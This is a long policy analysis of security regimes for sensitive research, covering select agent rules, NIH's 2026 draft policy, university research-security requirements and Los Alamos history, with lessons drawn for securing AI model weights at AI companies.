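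Many laboratories reduced the number of people who needed clearance, rearranged rooms so that fewer staff came near Tier 1 agents, or cut back visits by outside scientists. Others gave up select agents altogether. By Morse's count, over 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval at the end of 2012, compared with 230 organizations and 8,902 people at the end of 2024. The two counts may use different definitions of a site, and funding also changed over those years. If the decline is real, it is partly a benefit because it probably removed access that people did not need, but it also means that some students and visitors never learn the work. Berger and colleagues described these effects but did not estimate how common they were, because they had spoken to too few institutions.

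The benefits are even harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents from 2004 to 2010, but nobody had counted thefts before the rules existed. Many listed pathogens also live in soil or animals, where a person with some training could find them, so locking up laboratory samples matters most for pathogens like the smallpox virus, which no longer circulates. Model weights are like smallpox because nobody can collect them outside the company, while an algorithmic method is more like anthrax bacteria in soil because a competent rival may find it independently.

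### NIH's draft policy of 2026

The guidelines that came out of Asilomar still apply mainly to experiments involving recombinant DNA. On August 19, 2026, NIH proposed replacing them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending oversight to all laboratory research that could endanger human health and involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, or toxins and infectious proteins. The new policy would cover a laboratory growing tuberculosis bacteria even if nobody had altered their genes.

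In exchange, NIH promised "removing red tape for low-risk research". The federal government, the local committee or the investigator would oversee the work, depending on its risk. This is sensible as long as people classify their work correctly, which is not always easy. For example, the poultry laboratory that received H5N1 from CDC in 2014 believed it was working with a mild flu.

The draft would also cover more of an institution's research. Any institution that receives NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biohazard research, including projects with other funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* criticizes the existing guidelines for not covering the growing share of research done without federal money. The draft would close only part of that gap, because a company that takes no NIH money could still ignore it. Most AI companies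 could likewise ignore any rule that depended on research grants.

Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before late April 2027. It is mainly a biosafety policy, and NIH raised biosecurity only as one of the topics for comment. The select agent rules would remain the main protection against theft.

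### The review at Rocky Mountain Laboratories

On October 15, 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services announced a review of how NIH vets staff with access to dangerous pathogens at Rocky Mountain Laboratories, its BSL-4 site in Hamilton, Montana. The announcement contained no findings, and the inspector general gave little explanation beyond concerns in Congress, according to Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026).

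Those concerns go back to January 25, when customs officers at Detroit's airport stopped two of the laboratory's scientists returning from the Republic of Congo with 113 vials in a case. On June 2, prosecutors charged both scientists with conspiring to smuggle biological material and with lying to federal officers, allegedly by describing the contents as diagnostic and testing equipment. By then, the FBI had tested 20 of the vials. Seventeen contained deactivated mpox virus, one contained chickenpox virus and two contained human DNA. ABC News' *Scientists charged with bringing deactivated mpox virus into US, lying to authorities* (2026) adds that, according to the charges, the scientists had no permits.

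No court had ruled on any of this when the review began, but some accounts treat the allegations as facts. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Letter to Director Bhattacharya* (2026) states that the scientists "falsely claimed" what was in the case. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana* refers to "deadly viruses", although the mpox virus the FBI found could no longer infect anyone. A whistleblower's complaint, still unproven, also alleges that the laboratory let the scientists back into its high-containment rooms after the airport stop. In May, Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana cited the complaint when he asked the inspector general to investigate.

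The case exposes a weakness in formal screening whether or not the scientists are guilty. The law bars people under indictment, and officials can act on suspicion only in cases involving terrorism or foreign agents. A scientist whom customs officers had stopped and questioned would therefore still pass the FBI check. The charges came more than four months after the airport stop, and until then decisions about access depended largely on the employer's judgment of suitability. Sheehy asked for a review of those decisions, but it is unclear whether the inspector general's plan, which covers vetting in general, will examine them.

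Many scientists distrust the motives behind the case. The Spokesman-Review's *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026) describes stepped-up arrests and public condemnation of federal virologists. Laboratory staff who share that distrust may hesitate to report a colleague's odd behavior, which would weaken a suitability program that depends on such reports.

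### Rules and researchers' own norms

Researchers' own norms produced the 1974 pause, the idea of matching containment to risk, and the local committees. The security measures came after specific events: shipping controls after Harris's order, registration and FBI checks after the anthrax letters, and suitability programs after the accusation against Ivins. Some institutions had screened staff or added barriers before 2012 although no federal select agent rule required it, but those with Defense Department funding already had to meet the department's physical security standards. There is little sign that biologists as a profession would have adopted registration or background checks if the law had not required them.

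Biodefense researchers did come to accept regulation. *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (Sutton 2009) reports a survey of 509 lead researchers with biodefense funding in 2007 and 2008, of whom 198 answered. Of those who answered, 93.4 percent said that the government should regulate select agents, and 88.4 percent wanted more specific requirements for biosafety training. They were less impressed by particular measures, and about a quarter called the inventory useless. Morse cites the survey as showing that researchers thought the FBI check was the most effective part of the rules, but only 16.7 percent ranked it first out of ten. The survey also missed anyone who had already left the field in frustration.

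Sutton found that researchers worried more about breaking a rule by accident than about being hurt. On a scale from 1 to 5, 64 percent rated their fear of a career-damaging violation at 3 or higher, while 84 percent rated their fear of injury or death at 3 or lower. These figures somewhat overstate the contrast, because people who chose 3 count as worried in the first and unworried in the second. Fifty-nine percent said they would use an anonymous hotline for legal questions, and Texas Tech opened one in 2008. An AI company could cheaply set up a similar hotline for researchers who are unsure whether a conference talk reveals too much.

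The Uehiro Centre's *Should bio scientists think about bio weapons* (2010) argued that biosecurity is hard or impossible without scientists' cooperation, and that scientists' norms can change, as physicists' did after the discovery of nuclear fission. Germany, a partial alternative to the American approach, passed no new biosecurity law after 2001. It relied on older biosafety laws, which require scientists to have certain qualifications and a state license to work with dangerous pathogens. Nobody has shown which country's approach makes theft from scientists harder.

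One test of whether a rule has become a habit is how people behave where it does not apply. The departments of health and agriculture, which jointly run the select agent program, failed a version of this test when they sold used laboratory equipment. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'* reports that the departments sold 1,316 pieces between 2022 and 2025, including nine freeze dryers and mass spectrometers that were subject to export controls. GAO's investigators used false identities to obtain four pieces that experts considered a biosecurity risk. The departments had focused on decontaminating the equipment and had not assessed what a buyer might do with it.

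## Research security requirements at universities

Almost all American university research falls outside the select agent rules because it involves no dangerous germs, and professors publish it as soon as they can. Since 2021, the US government has asked universities to protect this research too, mainly from foreign governments that might steal it or secretly pay researchers. This protection is called research security. Universities are expected to provide it while keeping their research open, so they can't simply stop publishing, as an AI company can.

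### Open unless classified

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was strengthening its military with technology from American universities, and some wanted to restrict unclassified papers and conference talks. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded in 1982 that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the transfer.

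In September 1985, President Reagan issued NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The products of this research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the research, and it had to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

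The White House argued for this policy on the grounds that restrictions would prevent only a small loss while threatening the free exchange of ideas. It held that American science owed its strength to that exchange, and that this strength was essential to national security. It conceded that a more significant problem might develop as universities worked more closely with government and industry.

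A scientist under this policy knows from the start whether a project is secret. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in Physics Today, welcomed the policy as a milestone in a dispute dating from 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole. The directive's last sentence does leave one, because it allows any restriction Congress has enacted.

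Reagan's definition of fundamental research excluded proprietary research, so the policy never protected an AI company's unpublished training methods from government control. But many of the scientists who develop those methods learned their habits at universities that relied on the policy.

### Who is covered and what they certify

By the late 2010s, officials worried mainly about China, and more about researchers' ties to China than about published papers. Some professors had not told their American funders about a salary, a grant or a second laboratory there. In January 2021, in the last week of his first term, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), ordering agencies to require fuller disclosure of such ties and to require a research security program at any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science support.

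Congress added to these requirements in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Senior researchers on a federal grant application must certify that they have had research security training. They must also certify that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", roughly a scheme through which a rival government pays researchers and expects improper favors, such as unauthorized transfers of research.

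*Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024) turned the memorandum into a common standard for universities, other nonprofit research institutions and federally funded research centers. Arati Prabhakar was then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The $50 million federal funding threshold is a three-year average in 2022 dollars. The standard does not cover companies, however much federal money they receive.

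| Element | Whom it affects | What the institution has to certify |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The institution | A program consistent with advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within a year of its publication |
| Foreign travel security | Researchers who travel abroad for work | Training at least once every six years, plus a record of trips if the funder sees a security risk |
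| Research security training | All senior researchers on federal grants | Everyone has completed the government's modules or an equivalent course |
| Export control training | Researchers who work with technology that the law restricts from leaving the country | Everyone has completed a course on the rules |

The 2024 guidelines have research security training in place of the "insider threat awareness and identification" listed in Trump's memorandum. An insider threat program, like those at laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens, requires somebody to watch for warning signs and act on them. A university can satisfy the 2024 guidelines by having everyone take a course. Unless the university uses the government's modules, the course must include examples of how research has been improperly transferred abroad, but the guidelines don't require anyone to look for current cases.

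A university certifies its program by sending the agency a written or electronic statement that it has met the requirements. Prabhakar did not require an inspection first. Under the guidelines, agencies may require more for a riskier project, and are encouraged to do that before imposing a new rule on the whole institution.

### An unfinished program

The guidelines gave agencies six months to submit their plans and six more to put them into effect, then gave universities up to 18 months to comply. Counting from July 9, 2024, every covered university should have a complete program by January 9, 2027. But each agency sets its own dates, and the law firm BakerHostetler warned universities in *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* against relying on the commonly quoted deadline of July 2026. An agency whose policy took effect in January 2025 would expect certification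 in July 2026, while one that waited until April 2025 could not expect it before the end of October 2026.

The agencies have not kept to this schedule. The *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025), from the university association COGR, described the cybersecurity standard and the travel course as still pending at the end of September 2025. By then, under the guidelines, every agency's policy should have been in effect for over two months. The Defense Department's plan was still in progress.

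By late November 2026, universities were still waiting for official confirmation of the final requirements. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026), nobody had defined what complying with the cybersecurity element would mean. The guidelines refer universities to a NIST report, which NIST wrote as a collection of resources rather than a list of requirements. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, spent nine months drafting a substitute with a group of universities and federal agencies. An interagency committee has recommended the draft to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The agencies had asked EDUCAUSE to keep it private while they deliberated, but in October 2026 they asked EDUCAUSE to release it, and EDUCAUSE agreed.

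Under this proposal, a university would write a plan that names who is responsible for what, explains how the university manages risk in federally funded research, and considers how to adopt 14 cybersecurity controls that NSF chose. It would review the plan at least every three years and after any serious incident. Lead researchers would have to attest with each grant application that their teams understand their part in the plan. This would add paperwork, but it could have helped at Eastern, the university that Huising and Silbey studied, where inspectors found that nobody could say who was responsible for safety.

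Training is the one element that is widely in force. The Department of Energy has required it for applications since May 1, 2025, and NSF since October 10, 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Training for Research Security*. UMBC (2025), a public university in Maryland, told its researchers in September 2025 that NIH would begin requiring it on January 25, 2026. NIH withdrew that plan before the month was over and later issued a narrower one. For applications due on or after May 25, 2026, NIH requires all senior researchers to certify that they have completed the training within the previous 12 months. NASA followed on August 5. It accepts a module of about an hour, according to UCLA's *NASA Research Security Training Requirement*.

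In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed much stricter conditions for federal grants, including a ban on collaborating with certain foreign institutions without a compelling reason, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Congress has blocked the proposal until December 11, 2026, and AIBS, an association of biologists, wants it to extend the block (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026). NSF had planned to align its own rules with the proposal but dropped the idea for now, as van Deelen (2026) reported in November in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*.

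### Two settlements over cybersecurity

Universities have already paid for false promises about security under older rules. Defense contracts require anyone who holds certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow a NIST list of 110 security measures. A contractor that falsely claims to follow them may violate the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that lets the government recover up to three times its losses. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

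Pennsylvania State University agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle Justice Department allegations that, between 2018 and 2023, it failed to put required security measures in place under 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The Justice Department also alleged that the university gave the Defense Department misleading dates for fixing the gaps and used an outside cloud service that did not meet the Defense Department's security requirements. The case began with a lawsuit by Matthew Decker, former chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory, who received $250,000.

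In September 2025, the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles Georgia Tech's research contracts, settled a lawsuit for $875,000 over a laboratory that did cyber-defense research for the military. According to the government, the laboratory did not run antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. Georgia Tech had allegedly approved this, against its own policy, to satisfy the professor who ran the laboratory. In December 2020, Georgia Tech also reported a security score of 98 out of 110 for a campus-wide computer system. The government alleged that no such system existed and that the score did not describe any system the laboratory used for its contracts. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought the lawsuit and shared $201,250.

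Neither university admitted liability, and no court ruled on the facts. The government did not allege that anyone had stolen data. Georgia Tech had argued that the restrictions did not apply because the research was meant for publication, and that the government had publicized the results itself. If Georgia Tech was right, part of the dispute was about where fundamental research ends, which NSDD-189 was supposed to settle in advance. The argument is less convincing as a defense of the score, because a university that believes a rule does not apply can say so instead of reporting near-perfect compliance.

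The alleged arrangement at Georgia Tech resembles the one that accident investigators found at Texas Tech, where the safety office could not overrule a professor. The Georgia Tech professor was an expert on computer security, so ignorance was probably not the problem. Many researchers at AI companies also know enough about computers to argue plausibly that a security tool is useless or slows their work, and a manager may find it hard to contradict them.

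Both cases came to light because people whose job was security went to court. These whistleblowers had a good financial reason to sue, since they received 20 percent of the money from Penn State and 23 percent of the money from Georgia Tech. The sums were small for the universities. Penn State's payment was about a tenth of 1 percent of the more than $1.2 billion it spends on research each year. Lawyers' fees, bad publicity and the fear of losing contracts may be stronger deterrents. The University of Pittsburgh (2026) has warned its researchers not to certify that training is complete until it is, because a false certification can lead to civil or criminal liability.

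### What the rules cost universities

COGR surveyed its members in 2022 about the expected cost of the new disclosure rules. It estimated that in the first year a smaller research institution would spend over $100,000 on average and a larger one over $400,000, and that the national total would exceed $50 million. Most of this was for staff time and computer systems, and much of it would recur every year. The estimates did not include the four-part security programs, whose requirements did not yet exist.

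COGR has an interest in high estimates because the government has limited what it reimburses universities for administration since 1991, and COGR has long wanted it to pay more. Its members were also predicting costs rather than reporting what they had spent. But the government has not published a better estimate, and universities have to pay staff to check foreign contracts and advise travelers even if no grant covers the expense.

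The compulsory course takes relatively little time. If 3,000 researchers each spend an hour on it every year, the total is about a year and a half of one person's working time. Delays are probably a greater burden. Penn State asks researchers to request a security review at least three weeks before they take university data, software or controlled information abroad. Penn State's *Town hall discusses research security, global collaboration in a shifting world* (2026) reports that Andrew Read, the university's senior vice president for research, told more than 600 staff that federal research security regulations and policies had increased by 172 percent in a decade. Read supported scrutiny of risky partners but objected to the budget office's proposal because it would also slow low-risk collaborations.

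### Researchers of Chinese origin

Critics say the government's campaign has frightened away honest researchers, especially those born in China. Much of their evidence comes from the years of the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors charged some academics with hiding Chinese ties from their funders, and several cases collapsed.

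In 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona worked with the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, to survey nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 leading American research universities. About 51 percent of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others. Almost 20 percent of the scientists of Chinese descent had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration with scientists in China during the previous three years, as had 12 percent of the others. Most of the scientists of Chinese descent who had done so cited the China Initiative as a reason, but most of the others did not.

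The difference in fear is too large to dismiss easily, but the difference in ended collaborations is harder to interpret. Scientists of Chinese descent probably had more collaborations with China to end, and the pandemic had interrupted travel for everyone.

Yu Xie of Princeton University and four colleagues reported similar fears in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns on the issue, organized the survey in the winter of 2021–22. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and many people who think about emigrating never do.

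Publication records, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. Ruixue Jia and three colleagues analyzed the records of over 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. After NIH began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018, the productivity of scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China fell relative to that of scientists with collaborators in other countries, especially when the analysis accounted for their papers' impact. This supports the critics, although worsening relations with China and China's pandemic closures could also have harmed these scientists' work.

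The government has replied that it targets conduct, not ancestry. Matthew Olsen, then the Justice Department's head of national security, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign of prejudice in its cases, but that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. The CHIPS and Science Act forbids research security measures that target people by race, ethnicity or national origin. Prabhakar told agencies to make universities certify that they protect researchers' rights, and acknowledged that officials had encouraged collaboration with China only a decade earlier.

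A neutral rule can still affect people unequally. Read pointed out that a former student who now works at a foreign institution may raise questions that did not exist when the relationship began. A professor who studied in Beijing will know more people at foreign institutions than one who studied in Boston. Researchers may well find a yearly course less frightening than an FBI investigation, but the surveys cannot show how the 2024 guidelines have affected them, because all the surveys came earlier and mostly measured fear of prosecution.

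AI companies should take this evidence seriously. In 2022, scientists with a first degree from China made up 38 percent of the top-tier AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with an American first degree, according to the think tank MacroPolo. If employees with Chinese degrees expect to be suspected first, they have a strong reason not to tell the security team about a strange message from a former classmate, which is the kind of report the team needs.

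### Signatures and behavior

In August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) said that American research "remains open and is more secure as a result of NSPM-33". The White House gave no measurements to support either claim and was still planning cybersecurity guidelines for research institutions. The following month, Rice University won NSF funding for the first national survey of foreign influence in American higher education, which may provide better data.

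Certification records show only whether people completed research security training. Since May 2026, the software that prepares grant proposals at MIT has blocked NIH applications if anyone's training is missing or more than 12 months old, according to MIT's *NIH Research Security Training and Disclosures*. Almost every applicant there will therefore have taken the course, including those who gave it little attention. The institution then certifies the training by signing the application's face page, as the University of Minnesota's *NIH Policy Updates* explains. The phishing trials give little reason to expect that a course alone will change what people do.

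The Defense Department has produced some evidence of changed conduct by examining universities' foreign relationships instead of courses. The Association of American Universities (AAU) notes that the department keeps a list of foreign institutions it considers a threat, and that a law passed for 2025 bars it from funding universities that do fundamental research with them. Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, reports that the department ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 actions to end relationships, some of them precautionary and involving institutions that were not on the list. The department praised seven universities, including Penn State, for doing more than required.

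The universities changed their behavior under a threat to their funding, as Texas Tech had after its explosion. It is less clear whether research became safer, because the department did not say whether anything had leaked through these relationships, and it was reporting on the success of its own program. The law also restricts unclassified research that scientists intend to publish. Reagan's directive was meant to avoid such restrictions, although it allows them when Congress enacts them.

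Since the period covered by its settlement, Penn State has hired research security staff and built a closed server for sensitive federal data. This suggests that the university took the problem seriously, but it does not show whether researchers put their files on the server or keep copies on their laptops.

Universities could check whether researchers follow security rules by searching a sample of laptops for files that belong on the closed server, or by comparing the foreign trips in their security records with the trips for which they reimbursed airfare. Any certification scheme for AI companies would need similar checks, because the Georgia Tech case suggests that an organization can report an excellent score while one of its laboratories runs without antivirus software.

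## Los Alamos as a research laboratory under secrecy rules

Few institutions have tried to combine an academic staff with state secrets for as long as Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which opened in 1943 to design the atomic bomb. It recruited its first scientists largely from universities. According to GAO, the University of California was its only operator until June 2006, when a consortium that included the university took over.

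### Oppenheimer's colloquium

Some physicists wanted to restrict their own publications before the government asked them to. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* recounts that refugee physicists in the United States proposed withholding papers on uranium fission in 1939. Their American colleagues did not agree at first, but after war broke out in Europe, a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them. In June 1940, a new federal defense committee took charge of the research and required security clearances and strict compartmentalization.

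General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the bomb project in 1942, believed in compartmentalization. He later wrote that people should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. He expected this to limit what any spy could learn and to keep scientists on their assigned work instead of satisfying their curiosity. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) adds that Groves considered the scientists' contributions crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. He could therefore have considered a rule reasonable even if it annoyed physicists.

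Many Los Alamos scientists had already worked under compartmentalization on other war projects and thought it did harm. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) sets out their reasons. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to solve problems together, many of which nobody could foresee until the work was well under way. The bomb also had to be ready by the time the factories had produced enough uranium or plutonium. Compartmentalization requires someone to decide in advance who needs to know what, which is difficult when nobody knows where the next problem will arise.

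J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, accepted tight control of outside contact in return for free discussion inside. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the result. Groves had wanted the scientists in uniform but backed down when many potential recruits objected. Guards and two fences surrounded the technical area, censors read personal mail, and until the fall of 1944 residents could leave the vicinity only in emergencies. Inside, people could read any document that would help their work, and no rule governed conversation. Oppenheimer also held a weekly technical colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, but Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still prohibited discussion of the factories' production schedules, although Los Alamos needed to know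 them.

The scientists were often careless. Night patrols confiscated about 30 unlocked documents a week. More seriously, two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Both could attend the colloquium, which was closed to David Greenglass, an Army machinist who also spied, so status was a poor guide to loyalty. Stricter compartments would have limited what Fuchs heard from others, but his own work on the design of the plutonium bomb gave him access to much of what he passed on.

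Oppenheimer's laboratory had a bomb ready to test in July 1945. Nobody can say how much time its open discussion saved, because no other laboratory attempted the same task under Groves's preferred rules. Compartmentalization did create a safety risk at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff there had not been told enough to know that storing too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to get the Army's permission to explain the danger.

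Groves also made an exception for Oppenheimer. In mid-1943, a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party and listed replacing him as one option. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "without delay" because he considered him essential. An AI company with one irreplaceable researcher will face the same pressure to make an exception.

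### The Rudman report

In March 1999, amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the weapons laboratories. A panel led by the former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses, visited five sites and concluded in June that the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, "embodied science at its best and security of secrets at its worst" (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999).

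The laboratories had guarded their buildings much better than their information. Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed guard, but the panel thought a foreign agent could probably apply for a pass, walk in and start a conversation. One weapons laboratory had given high-level clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need access to secrets. Elsewhere, people had received clearances to shorten their walk from the car. A laboratory told to check outgoing email for leaks read the messages but not the attachments. Even in June 1999, after months of scandal, an employee could copy nuclear secrets onto a tape and carry it out in a pocket.

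The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board blamed security failures on both the scientists' attitudes and the Energy Department's structure. The researchers resented rules from administrators who could not follow their work. The administrators had no clear chain of command. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had answered to nine security offices. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, they always answered, "It depends." Managers who disliked a reform could wait for the next secretary, since the department had had nine in 22 years. In February 1998, Clinton ordered the department to overhaul its defenses against spies, and it took more than a year to send the laboratories a plan.

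The panel recommended a new agency for nuclear weapons, either largely self-governing within the department or fully independent. It wanted the agency to copy the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. A security official at that office took part in decisions at every level and had a vote equal to a program manager's. Planners included security in each satellite's budget from the start, and program managers were accountable for security breaches in their programs. The panel also wanted the laboratories to keep hiring immigrants and receiving foreign scientists, under better controls, because the quality of the research depended on both groups.

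The evidence for particular lapses is strong, because the panel drew on 25 years of earlier inspections that found the same faults. The panel's case for its remedy is weaker. It called the record of the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort", since agencies such as NASA had combined good science with respectable security under a simpler structure. But NASA does not design nuclear weapons, so it may have faced fewer determined spies. The panel also acknowledged that the damage from espionage was unknown and might be unknowable. Congress chose the first option and created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) within the department.

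### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The scandal had begun in 1995, when an American intelligence agency obtained a Chinese document that described seven American warheads. The information in it had been available for more than a decade at the weapons laboratories, the Defense Department and private contractors. Yet investigators opened only one case, which was limited to one of the warheads (the W-88), a four-year period, and bomb designers at the national laboratories. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticized the inquiry as too narrow.

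The main suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired Lee in March 1999, and newspapers presented him as a probable spy. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but they never charged him with passing secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologized to Lee for the way he had been held.

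Lee had committed a serious breach by copying nuclear weapons codes to an unclassified computer system and onto portable tapes, some of which investigators never recovered. They discovered this only after they had begun to suspect him of something else. Where security is as lax as the panel described, investigating almost any short list of suspects will probably turn up someone who has broken a rule, and the discovery will then seem to confirm the original suspicion.

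Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said Lee's ethnicity was a major reason investigators had focused on him. The Energy Department official who had led the early inquiry denied this. Vrooman had been criticized for his own part in the case, which gave him a reason to blame others, but the narrowness of the search makes his account plausible. Some Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. An AI company that treated an employee this way would risk losing many of its researchers, because many of them studied in China, and it still would not know whether it had caught the right person.

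### The disks that never existed

On July 7, 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Officials believed that employees had ignored procedures and attempted a cover-up in both cases. On July 16 the director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work except what he considered critical.

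GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the laboratory and NNSA sorted 384 activities by risk before restarting them. The 341 low-risk ones, such as office work and unclassified computing, could restart once supervisors had met each employee individually and staff had completed the required reading and training. All had permission to restart by August 18, 2004. The 25 medium-risk activities had it by mid-December. The 18 most dangerous, which included work with nuclear materials and classified disks, took longest. The stand-down officially ended on May 27, 2005, after more than ten months. Press accounts such as SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005) reported that it lasted seven months, probably because most work had resumed by then.

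The investigation found that nobody had ever made the missing disks. Someone had entered their numbers in the inventory, and employees later falsified records to hide the mistake. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that someone had signed an inventory sheet although nobody had taken the inventory. The laboratory fired two people, and Nanos said the mystery might have been solved quickly if not for the false record.

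### What the shutdown cost

The laboratory estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, while NNSA estimated that it cost at most $370 million. GAO did not accept either figure as accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the stand-down. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from two accounting choices.

The first was how to count a unit that had partly resumed work. GAO gives the example of a unit with labor costs of $10,000 a day that spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work, 50 percent on medium-risk and 10 percent on high-risk.

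| Work that has resumed | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and medium-risk | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| All | $0 | $0 |

NNSA knew that its method overstated the cost but could not verify the laboratory's estimates of how people divided their time. The second choice was whether to include management and other support for research that was still suspended. The laboratory left out most of this support, which would have raised its cost estimate to about $155 million. Neither cost estimate covered later repairs or the future cost of delays.

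Managers said that almost all programs had caught up by the end of September 2005, although they had an interest in saying so. Some losses were harder to make up. The laboratory canceled a training session for international nuclear inspectors, and some inspectors went into the field without it.

### Inventories, blame and blanket shutdowns

Errors in an inventory can cause false alarms as well as hide thefts. If one entry in 10,000 is wrong, a list of 80,000 disks contains about eight errors, while a list of 5,000 probably contains none. Los Alamos had over 80,000 classified disks and drives in late 2003. After earlier reports of missing disks, it moved data to secure networks and cut the number to about 35,000 before the stand-down, then to 20,000 during it. The laboratory therefore made three-quarters of the reduction without closing. An AI company could similarly reduce its copies of model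 weights, and could have someone other than the person who registers a copy check that it exists.

The two dismissals are compatible with a just culture if the employees lost their jobs for falsifying records and not for the original mistake. Earlier in 2004, other staff had properly reported a disk that someone had destroyed without the right paperwork. But Nanos also publicly blamed "cowboys" who ignored the rules, and halted the work of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the disks. This may have taught some of them that reporting a discrepancy could shut down the laboratory. In June 2005, an employee who had inhaled acid fumes took seven weeks to tell management, despite being hospitalized. One case proves little, but the delay is discouraging because it came after ten months of safety reviews.

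Nanos had reasons for a general halt beyond the disks. The laboratory counted 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year before the stand-down, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. A rise of that size could easily be due to chance, but 11 accidents in 15 months, two of them nearly fatal, were alarming. GAO also reports that the reviews found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns. Only 430 had to be fixed before work resumed, which suggests that the laboratory could have dealt with most of the concerns without stopping work.

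The Energy Department took a narrower measure at its other sites, telling them on July 23 to stop using the same kinds of classified disks until they had counted them. Almost all resumed within six weeks, at a reported total cost of $13.2 million. Unlike Los Alamos, these sites had not recently lost track of disks or injured a student, so the comparison is imperfect, but it supports stopping only the activity in doubt. AI companies can also limit what they halt, as OpenAI did when it paused training.

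Security failures continued after the stand-down. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) records that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006, six years after NNSA was created. GAO also found that the laboratory's annual performance evaluations did not sufficiently reward long-term improvements in security.

### A laboratory without competitors

The public knows far more about this stand-down than about the one at Fort Detrick, largely because Congress asked its auditors to investigate. The government owned Los Alamos and could demand the records. It kept paying the university throughout the stand-down and moved to withhold only $14.3 million. An AI company would bear the whole cost of a shutdown and might prefer to keep the reasons private.

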